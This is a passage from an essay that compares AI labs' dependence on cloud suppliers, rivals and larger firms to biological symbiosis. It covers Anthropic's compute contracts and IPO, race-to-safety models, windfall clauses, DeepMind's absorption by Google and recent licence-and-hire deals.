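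Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies for customers. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The three companies see Anthropic's prices and terms, much as the FTC's staff feared, and could promote their own models instead. Anthropic's own customers have made no comparable promise, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that they can leave at any time.

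### Moving between chips

Anthropic has tried to avoid relying on a single chip design. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Exclusivity has also weakened. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* described Claude as the only one of the three major AI models available on all three big clouds, though Amazon was still Anthropic's main cloud partner.

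Moving is still expensive. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls a change of provider "costly, time-consuming" and warns that its computing could become less efficient. It has not published a figure, and the closest is from the research firm PitchBook (2026), which estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's computers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, including spare capacity and slower service. PitchBook made that estimate before the prospectus came out, and a move would probably cost more now because the contract is much larger.

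Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, while SpaceX would have to give it only 90 days' notice. Anthropic could rent capacity at short notice to fill the gap, but that usually costs more per unit, and there may not be enough available.

### Renting from a rival

SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, so Anthropic is renting computing from a direct competitor, as it does from Google. Google and the startup Reflection AI have also signed rental deals with SpaceX, according to 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. OpenAI, which once got nearly all its computing from Microsoft, began using Google's cloud in 2025 and that November agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. Meta also agreed in 2025 to rent computing from Google, according to press reports.

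Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is unusually large for a contract so easy to end. At full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Sean calculates that the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $34 billion a year combined, if spread evenly over their contracts.

The short notice period was deliberate. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk as writing in May 2026, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX then used the exit clause to argue to the Securities and Exchange Commission that its business did not substantially depend on the contracts. It added that it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models.

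That claim is plausible while computing is scarce, and the same scarcity puts Anthropic in a much weaker position than SpaceX, its landlord. But SpaceX also depends on Anthropic for revenue. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. If chips became plentiful, Anthropic could find another supplier, and SpaceX might struggle to find another tenant of that size. Their dependence, like that of the yeast and the alga, comes largely from the conditions around them and could disappear if those conditions changed.

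The companies have already extended the contracts' initial period. Under the June terms, either side could give notice from about August 2026. The October terms moved that date to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts suggested that the arrangement would end by mid-2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Nobody had reported a notice of cancellation.

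### Harder to leave, but easier to replace

Leaving Amazon or Google has become much more expensive for Anthropic since the FTC's report, because it would have to keep paying for computing it no longer used. But each supplier is technically easier to replace, since Claude already runs on the others' chips. Anthropic now depends more on its suppliers as a group, although it depends less on any one of them.

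This dependence is still weaker than that of *Buchnera*, which has no way to recover the genes it has lost. A contract makes leaving expensive, but the company can still leave, and the contract eventually expires. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, by Sean's count. That is more than its entire minimum commitment to Amazon, although spending it that way would leave little for its next model.

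Companies can nevertheless lose abilities as the Black Queen hypothesis describes. A developer that rents everything saves the cost of employing people who know how to build and run data centres, and after some years it may have nobody who can. Anthropic is moving slightly the other way. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, it will lease chips itself and house them in data centres that partners build and manage. This should make it less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it, but it will still depend on the partners, and most of the leased equipment will come through Broadcom.

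## Shared reproduction: tying each partner's future to the other's

Dependence keeps partners together without giving either a stake in the other's success. In biology, unrelated partners have that stake when they can reproduce only together.

### When helping the host pays

A symbiont that passes vertically, from a host to its offspring, does better when the host has more offspring. West and colleagues call this effect partner-fidelity feedback.

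A simplified rule shows how strong this feedback has to be. Suppose a symbiont gives up c copies of itself to help its host have more offspring. If all the symbionts in that host travelled in its offspring, the help would produce b extra copies of them. But only a share v of their transmission is vertical, and the helper's relatedness to the other symbionts in the host is r. Helping then pays if

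v × r × b > c.

With c = 1 and b = 4, the left side is 3.24 when v and r are both 0.9, well above c, so a symbiont benefits from helping. If most transmission is by infection, so that v is 0.2, the left side falls to 0.72 and a symbiont does better by keeping its resources. The left side also falls to 0.72 if v stays at 0.9 and r drops to 0.2, because most of the benefit then goes to strains that didn't help. Frank (1994), in *Kin selection and virulence in the evolution of protocells and parasites*, notes that parasites within a group can harm it even when groups never exchange members.

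The rule leaves out the possibility that a healthy host releases more symbionts to infect others, so a little help can benefit a symbiont even when v is zero. It also leaves out a link between v and r, since a host that passes only a few bacteria to each egg raises the relatedness among them.

### Forcing symbionts to travel with their hosts

In 1991, James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested how transmission affects the harm a virus does to its host, using a virus that infects *E. coli*. The virus slows the bacterium's growth without killing it. It passes to both daughter cells when the bacterium divides, and it can also leave to infect new cells. The virus carried a gene for antibiotic resistance, so an antibiotic would kill any cell that lost the virus. When the researchers prevented new infections, the variants that slowed their hosts least took over. When they allowed new infections,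 more harmful variants spread.

In a later experiment, Messenger, Molineux and Bull (*Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, 1999) alternated periods of purely vertical transmission with episodes in which the virus had to infect new hosts. The vertical periods were eight times as long in one treatment as in the other. When the virus had to infect new hosts more often, it evolved to multiply faster and harm its hosts more.

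*Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* tested whether a similar virus could evolve new benefits for its host. A referee, whose comments appear in PeerJ's *Review History*, pointed out that, contrary to the prediction, viruses with few or moderate chances to infect new cells did more harm than viruses that spread only by infection. The referee found the results hard to interpret, and suggested that the vertically transmitted viruses might have been more helpful to the particular bacteria they had evolved in.

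The prediction did hold in an animal. Many jellyfish house single-celled algae that feed them, and mostly acquire them from seawater. Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, passed algae only from parent to offspring in one treatment and only by infection in the other. The infectious algae multiplied faster inside their hosts and left them more readily, while the hosts grew less and had fewer young. But the algae were less successful when they did too much damage to their hosts. This may help explain why algae in the sea remain mostly helpful even though they spread by infection.

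All these partners had a history together, but Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, made a new partnership. They injected bacteria into a fungus, *Rhizopus microsporus*, through a hollow tip no more than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. *E. coli* multiplied in clumps, which the fungus walled off, and none reached the spores. A second bacterium, which naturally lives in other strains of the same fungus, got into a few spores.

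The researchers labelled this bacterium with a fluorescent protein, picked out the spores that contained it and grew only those, in ten separate lines. At first, 6.3 per cent of the spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 63 per cent of those without. After seven rounds of selection, they continued with the three best lines and a mixture of the others. By the tenth round, 75 per cent of the spores with bacteria germinated. Joint success, measured as the share of spores that contained bacteria multiplied by the share of those that germinated, rose from 0.0006 per cent to an average of 14 per cent.

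The fungus seems to have done most of the adapting. Nine mutations became common in it, and the researchers found none in the bacteria. The best line also put fewer bacteria into each spore. Even so, carrying the bacteria remained a disadvantage. When the researchers stopped removing spores without bacteria, the original pair almost disappeared within one round and the evolved pair within four or five.

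Shared inheritance therefore did not maintain itself. In nature, the partnership may persist because the bacterium makes a toxin that protects the fungus from amoebae and worms. In the experiment, it persisted because the sorting machine discarded every fungus that reproduced without the bacterium.

### Equal chances for unrelated genes

An animal's chromosomes are also partners that reproduce together. The animal inherits one copy of each chromosome from its mother and one from its father, and the two copies are usually unrelated. Meiosis, the kind of cell division that makes eggs and sperm, puts one of the two copies in each egg or sperm. Normally both copies have the same chance of getting in, which biologists call fair meiosis. When meiosis is fair, a gene cannot gain at the expense of its counterpart on the other copy, so it can leave more copies of itself only if the animal has more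 offspring.

Some genes cheat by reaching more than half of their carrier's offspring, and they can spread even while harming the animal. In house mice, a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype often reaches more than 90 per cent of a male carrier's offspring because it disables the sperm that lack it. A rare gene that reached 90 per cent of its carriers' offspring, in both sexes, would spread even if it cut the number of their offspring by 40 per cent. It would pass on 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 copies for every 0.5 passed on by a harmless gene that reaches half the offspring.

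The lottery between a gene's two copies has to be fair, but the results can be unequal. Any single egg contains only one of the copies. Rival companies could do something similar by agreeing how to divide the gains before they know which of them will win.

### Racing when a rival's success counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the incentive to cut corners on safety depends on what happens to the loser. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

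A team's payoff is:

- 1 if its own AI succeeds
- 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds
- 0 if there is a disaster

Enmity, e, is 1 if a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and 0 if it doesn't mind who wins. So 1 − e is the fraction of a rival's success that a team counts as its own, and it plays the same role as relatedness, r, in Hamilton's rule.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, it has raised the chance of disaster by ε. These effects balance when

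s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams and μ at 0.5, an enmity of 1 leads both teams to choose a safety level of 0.25, so the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to 50 per cent. At 0.25, both teams take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 90 per cent. These percentages depend on the numbers chosen and are not forecasts, but in the model lower enmity never raises the risk.

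Every team suffers equally in a disaster, but they race anyway, so a shared danger like the one that brought the labs together in autumn 2026 is not enough to align them. They also need a share in one another's success. A newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, leads to a similar conclusion. They found that firms may keep racing even when the expected value of winning is negative, because a rival's catastrophe would hit them whether they raced or not, and that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too.

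Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects, which also reduces the number of teams. But openness about capability can increase the risk. If both teams in the example know each other's capability, the risk rises from 75 to 83 per cent at an enmity of 1, and from 50 to 67 per cent at 0.5. *Information Hazards in AI Races* adds that the effect depends on how close the rivals are. They may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut more corners if they discover that they are close. The leading labs are only months apart, so comparing progress, as OpenAI proposed in November, could make their race more dangerous unless something else makes losing less harmful to them.

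### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

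In the race model, a leader whose only rival dropped out would have no incentive to skimp on safety. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggests that the clause was meant to remove that incentive, since preventing a dangerous race would be good for the world even if OpenAI lost.

But the clause binds only OpenAI, which also decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. The charter provides no outside judge and no penalty. It was still on the company's website in 2025, and there is no public sign that OpenAI has invoked the clause. When Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on several benchmarks in late 2025, Sam Altman reportedly declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. That response didn't break the promise, because nobody had shown that Google was about to build AGI, but it shows how hard the promise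 would be to trigger.

Under the clause, OpenAI would also give up its own next generation of models. Unlike a sterile worker bee, it would gain nothing from that sacrifice unless the agreement gave it a share in the other project.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause settles part of that division in advance. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI firms pledge to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a pledge to the race model. The winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. A second number, d, measures how little the firms value the donation: at 0 it is as good as winning, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The pledge multiplies enmity by

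(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The two teams in the earlier example had an enmity of 1 and a 75 per cent risk of disaster. If both pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls to about 0.56 and the risk to 55 per cent. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.125 to about 0.29, even though the winner gives half the prize away, because disaster is less likely. A pledge of about 79 per cent would eliminate the risk. But a windfall clause works only if the losers care about what the winner's money pays for. If d is 1, the multiplier is 1 whatever the teams pledge, so pledging makes them poorer without reducing the risk.

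Bova and colleagues found that firms have most to gain from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that they would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed, so that no firm could benefit without joining. Enforcement is harder because, as O'Keefe and colleagues recognized, a firm that won this kind of prize might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

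No frontier developer is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. It abolished the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit kept about 26 per cent of the company, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but this doesn't limit other shareholders' gains. None of these commitments depends on what rivals do, so they lack the feature that Bova and colleagues use to get everyone to join.

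Rivals could instead share profits directly. In the two-team example, the risk would fall from 75 to 50 per cent if the winner paid the loser a third of the prize, and to 25 per cent if it paid two-fifths. An equal split, the closest contractual equivalent to fair meiosis, would remove any reason to race.

Two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, the *Star* and the *Citizen*, began pooling their profits in 1940. They kept separate newsrooms but ran their business operations together. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that the arrangement violated antitrust law, and Congress created an exemption for newspapers the following year. In 2009 Gannett, which owned the *Citizen*, closed its print edition but kept its half of the joint business.

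AI developers would probably need an exemption too. They would also face the *Citizen*'s problem, since a company that receives half the profits either way has less reason to pay for its own next model. That might help if the aim is to slow the race, but it would also weaken the incentive to pay for safety research.

### Building together

Partners in a joint venture share a product as well as its profits. In 1974 General Electric and the French company now called Safran set up CFM International to make jet engines. Each owns half of the venture and builds different parts of the engine, so neither can supply a complete one without the other. In 2021 they extended the partnership to 2050, which gives them time to develop another generation of engines together. General Electric still makes larger engines on its own, so the two companies have tied together only one line of products.

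Such ties can also end. In 2012, Rolls-Royce sold its share of a similar venture, International Aero Engines, to the parent company of its partner Pratt & Whitney for $1.5 billion.

The leading AI developers have no known venture of this kind with one another. Stargate, the data-centre company announced in January 2025, brought OpenAI together with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, which supply money or computing and don't compete with it to build frontier models. Rivals have been more willing to share standards. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, but any of the three could drop it and still train its next model.

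An analysis from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an economic reason for this pattern. It compares two ways for developers to keep their AI systems from coming into conflict: making separate systems compatible through a common standard, or building one system together. A joint system would be harder to back out of and would leave no rival systems to bargain with each other. But the developers would have to merge their teams and agree on who controls the result, whereas a standard needs little enforcement once everyone uses it. Its author knew of no case in which rivals had built a single system to solve a coordination problem, but still thought a joint system likely if only a few private developers were involved and they took the stakes seriously.

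Developers would also have to agree on ownership shares and on whose goals the system should serve. The author expects agreement to be easier while developers are still unsure which terms would favour them. Fair meiosis depends on much the same uncertainty, since no gene has a better chance than another of being passed on.

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) describes a hypothetical consortium whose core members would share model weights during training. To join the core, a developer might need a fifth of the leading labs' computing power and 80 per cent of the best performance on standard benchmarks. A member that broke the rules would lose access within 72 hours.

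Weights are easy to copy, so an expelled member would keep everything it had downloaded and could build its next model from it, much as a symbiont that can infect new hosts survives the loss of the old one. Members would be more closely tied if the consortium held the weights and the computers itself and gave them shares instead of copies. Even then, a developer with enough money and staff could start again alone, so someone outside the partnership would have to fill the role of Giger's sorting machine, for example by denying computing power to any member that trained a frontier model by itself.

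## Host control of symbionts and the absorption of AI labs by larger firms

A joint venture depends on owners who can agree on terms, but many endosymbioses seem to last because the host controls its partner. Keeling and McCutcheon (2017), in *Endosymbiosis*, question the common assumption that organelles and nutritional symbioses benefit both sides, and describe them as power struggles. If they are right, endosymbiosis is a less comfortable precedent for AI labs than a merger of equals, because the firms that supply a lab's money and computing are usually much larger than the lab.

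### Who gains from living together

*Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism, carries green algae called *Chlorella* inside it. The algae supply sugar and oxygen, and the host supplies nitrogen. Each can still live alone, so Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, could measure how well each did alone and with the other. They varied the light and fed the hosts either a lot or a little.

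In the dark, hosts that carried algae died faster than they divided. In the brightest light, they grew about twice as fast as hosts without algae when food was plentiful, and five times as fast when it was scarce. Algae living outside hosts became more abundant as the light increased, but the number inside hosts peaked in dim light and fell in bright light, when each alga makes more sugar and a host needs fewer of them. At every light level, algae photosynthesized less efficiently inside hosts than outside, probably because the hosts restricted their nitrogen. Lowe and colleagues found no condition in which both partners did better together than apart.

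Other evidence supports this. *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival* reports that the host digests some of its algae even in the light, and digests more when it is starving. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) reports that algae that double in 3 days when living free take 70 to 100 days inside a coral. *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness* pooled results from many symbioses and found that symbionts neither gained nor lost overall from living with a host.

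Symbionts may benefit from their hosts in ways that laboratory experiments miss. A flask of algae contains no viruses or predators, and a host's protection from them might make up for an alga's slower growth. An exploitative relationship can also become mutually beneficial. *Modeling endosymbioses* cites two species whose relationship changed in this way while researchers grew them together for five years.

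Whether a symbiont benefits from living in a host also depends on how well it would do outside. Sørensen and colleagues point out that in Law and Dieckmann's model, a victim that has to devote enough resources to defence reproduces faster inside the host than outside, even though it would do best in a world without hosts. A small AI lab can be in the same position. It might prefer to stay independent if no lab had a rich backer, but once its rivals have one, accepting a backer may be its best remaining choice.

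The larger partner doesn't always dominate. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, calculate that when two partners cannot live apart, selection usually favours symbionts that exploit their host, especially if each host cell contains many of them. The host also evolves to exploit the symbionts, and the result is often a stalemate. A host that controls its symbionts can still come to depend on them. Minter, Lowe and colleagues compared strains of *Paramecium* and concluded that the host is more likely to become dependent than the alga living inside it.

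### How a cell takes over a bacterium

A bacterium needs more than food and shelter from its host to become an organelle. *Endosymbiosis* (2022), a chapter from Arizona State University, gives a common test: for at least some functions other than nutrition, an organelle relies on proteins that the host makes and sends in.

This reliance begins when genes move from the organelle to the host's nucleus. When an organelle breaks apart, fragments of its DNA sometimes end up in the host's chromosomes. Researchers reported in 2003 that chloroplast DNA had entered the nucleus in about one in 16,000 tobacco pollen grains. DNA rarely moves in the other direction, partly because a cell can survive losing one of its many organelles but not its nucleus.

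A gene that arrives in the nucleus is useless until it has a switch that the host's machinery can read and its protein has a tag that directs it to the organelle. The host can then make the protein in the main body of the cell, and channels in the organelle's membranes recognize the tag and pull the protein inside. After that, the organelle's own copy of the gene is redundant and can decay, much as *Buchnera*'s unneeded genes did.

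Human mitochondria are almost entirely under host control. Their own DNA encodes only 13 of their proteins, while the nucleus encodes more than 1,000 others, including the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA. Host proteins also wrap around a mitochondrion and pinch it in two, so the host largely controls when mitochondria divide.

A host may not need to take over many genes to gain this control. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired its photosynthetic bacterium much more recently, perhaps 100 million years ago. *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control* proposes that the bacterium lost a few genes central to important processes, including DNA replication. This would have left the only working versions in the host's nucleus, giving the host control of each process in a few steps.

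In 2024 Tyler Coale and colleagues described an organelle at about the same stage. The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains a former bacterium, now called a nitroplast, that turns nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use. X-ray images showed the nitroplast dividing in step with the alga, so that each daughter cell inherits one. The alga's genes encode many of the nitroplast's proteins, including some it needs for growth and division. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* adds that the partners have evolved together for about 91 million years, and that the nitroplast can no longer capture carbon for itself. The nitroplast has no way to leave the alga, but at least in culture, the alga can lose its nitroplast and survive when researchers supply nitrogen in the water.

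In nature, the host usually ends up controlling the symbiont, though other arrangements can work. In the simulations in *Intracellular signaling in proto-eukaryotes evolves to alleviate regulatory conflicts of endosymbiosis*, the best-performing lineage evolved host control of the symbiont's cell cycle, but some lineages that coordinated differently also did very well.

### What absorption means for a lab

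For an AI lab, capital and computing correspond to food, staff and know-how to genes, and the decision to start the next training run to cell division. Anthropic takes money and chips from Google and Amazon, but its own staff build its models and its own management decides when to train them, so by this test it is a symbiont rather than an organelle.

The comparison between hiring a lab's engineers and moving an organelle's genes to the nucleus fails on timing. The nucleus receives a copy of a gene, and the organelle keeps the original until the copy works. An engineer who changes employer leaves the old lab immediately. A firm can therefore take over a lab's abilities in a weekend, without the slow overlap that lets a cell and its symbiont adjust to each other.

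### Google and DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Unusually, the founders got Google to agree to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology and not to use it for military purposes. Google never published the names of the board's members.

DeepMind came to rely on Google for technology as well as money. In 2016 it moved its research to TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, and it began using Google's own chips. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company forgave £1.1 billion of its debt. It first reported a profit for 2020, when almost all its revenue came from other parts of Alphabet.

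In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the DeepMind team behind Streams, an app for hospital staff. DeepMind had earlier assured the public that patients' data would not be linked to Google's products, and it had appointed a panel of outside reviewers for its health work. The panel closed because of the move.

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to regain some independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. Hassabis told staff that April that the talks had ended without a deal. The newspaper also reported that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. By then Google owned the company, paid its bills and supplied its computers, so DeepMind had little to bargain with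 except the threat that its researchers would leave.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. The new unit, Google DeepMind, built the Gemini models. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons, in a statement that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, co-signed.

At every step of the comparison, DeepMind is the AI lab most like an organelle. It cannot raise its own capital, and it needs Google's approval to train a frontier model. But DeepMind also influenced Google, which put Hassabis, a DeepMind founder, in charge of the merged unit and so of Google's AI research. The symbiont may have influenced its host in a similar way in the first complex cells. The host was an archaeon, but its descendants have bacterial-type membranes, which many biologists attribute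 to genes from the symbiont.

### Licences, hires and purchases

Since 2024, large firms have used several ways to absorb an AI company's abilities without buying the whole company. The table covers AI labs and companies that supply or distribute AI. The sums for the first three deals with Microsoft and Google come from press reports.

| Company | Larger firm | Date | Sum | What independence remained |
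|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft | March 2024 | About $650 million | Separate company, but out of the frontier race |
| Character.AI | Google | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Separate company, but stopped building its own large models |
| Scale AI | Meta | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Separate company, without its founder |
| Windsurf | Google | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Another start-up bought what was left |
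| Groq | Nvidia | December 2025 | $20 billion | Separate company, without its chief executive |
| xAI | SpaceX | February 2026 | $250 billion in shares | None |
| Cursor | SpaceX | August 2026 | $60 billion in shares | None |
| Hugging Face | Nvidia | Agreed September 2026 | $12.9 billion | Independent until the deal closes |

In a licence-and-hire deal, the larger firm pays for the right to use a start-up's technology and recruits its founders and best engineers. The start-up survives, so the deal can avoid some of the scrutiny that a purchase attracts. Suleyman left Google and co-founded Inflection in 2022, then took most of its roughly 70 employees to Microsoft in 2024. Inflection turned to selling software to businesses. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal amounted to a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

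Character.AI made chatbots that play characters. Google paid the company for a licence and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with about 30 of its staff. Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, became a technical leader of Gemini.

The Windsurf deal shows how quickly such a transfer can happen. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a coding tool, for about $3 billion. That agreement lapsed on a Friday in July 2025, and Google hired the chief executive and some of the researchers the same day. The following Monday, Cognition, another coding start-up, announced that it would buy the rest of the company.

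News outlets sometimes describe these deals as purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* says that Nvidia bought the chip designer Groq, while Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* describes an agreement to license Groq's technology and hire its engineers. Groq said that it would keep operating independently. The distinction matters legally, but in these cases the company that remains has lost the people who knew how to build its next product, much as a symbiont decays after its host acquires its genes.

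Scale AI, which prepared training data for many of the leading labs, lost business after Meta bought nearly half of it. Meta's shares carried no votes, but Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI effort. OpenAI and Google soon reduced or ended their work with Scale because they did not trust a supplier in which a competitor held such a large stake, even without votes.

### The mergers of 2026

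Elon Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI when SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so no outside host captured the lab. The merger did give xAI a richer owner, which raised a further $75 billion when it went public in June.

SpaceX first supplied computing to Cursor, a popular coding assistant, then trained a model with it and finally bought it, which is almost the order that the biology suggests. Cursor had relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). In April it agreed to train models on SpaceX's computers. The agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to Europa Press' *SpaceX formaliza la adquisición de Cursor por 52.000 millones* (2026). The two companies released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July. SpaceX completed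 the purchase on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Many AI developers rely on Hugging Face to reach their users, though it is not a frontier developer itself. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI and had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026). In September he agreed to sell the company to Nvidia. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that about $11.9 billion of the price will go to investors and up to $1 billion to employees who stay on.

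That sale has not closed. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department has asked whether the sale would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised the platform would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. Delangue told CNBC he would run Hugging Face as a neutral platform within Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia pays $16.4b for Hugging Face*.

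Jensen Huang made that promise as Nvidia's chief executive, but by 19 November Nvidia had ousted its chief executive, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). His successor may well keep the promise, since developers could move to another platform if Nvidia favoured its own chips. But DeepMind's experience is a reason not to count on assurances that only the owner can enforce.

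### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic has so far avoided absorption, and in November 2026 it gained a source of capital that no single host controls by selling shares to the public. It sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, and its founders sold about 23 million of their own, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company raised about $105 billion from its public sale and a private sale of $26 billion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting all the shares it may still have to issue, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

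About a quarter of that $105 billion came from companies that supply the AI industry. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the private buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) also names Amazon. Their $26 billion bought less than 2 per cent of the company at the listing price, far too little to control it.

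The listing does more to free Anthropic from its investors than from its suppliers. A lab that can sell shares to thousands of buyers doesn't have to accept a host's conditions to pay for its next model. But $105 billion is only about 12 per cent of the roughly $900 billion Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing, and cash doesn't help much when suppliers have no spare chips. Its customers may matter more than its shareholders, because a lab that earns enough to pay for its own training has the best protection against being absorbed by a larger firm, as DeepMind was. According to Israel National News, Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent about $14 billion on infrastructure and computing.

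Public capital is also less dependable than a rich parent company. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers put a fair valuation at up to $2 trillion in early October, but that some were considering $1.1 trillion a month later. Alphabet supported DeepMind through years of losses, whereas a listed company's share price can fall within hours if it loses money or delays a model. Anthropic's directors can resist that pressure more easily than most, because its trust, not its shareholders, can choose most of them. Still, they will find it harder to hold back a model if investors stop buying the company's shares or employees paid in shares start to leave.

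### Fewer rivals, but larger ones

Absorption may reduce racing, since two labs under one owner have no reason to race each other. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams do mean less risk, but the reduction can be small. With the same numbers as before and an enmity of 1, going from five teams to four lowers the risk of disaster from 90 to 87.5 per cent.

The actual deals have done less than that. Inflection left the race, but its staff gave Microsoft a team that could build its own models, so one competitor replaced another. SpaceX bought Cursor to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The merger of DeepMind and Google Brain did combine two labs, but it was meant to speed up Google's work. All these deals joined a lab to a parent, a supplier or a distributor, and none joined two leading rivals.

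A large owner might still be more cautious. Google has a search business and a reputation to lose if its AI causes a disaster. A few big firms may also find it easier to negotiate a truce than a dozen small ones would. But a firm with profits from advertising or rockets can keep racing long after outside investors would have stopped funding an independent lab.

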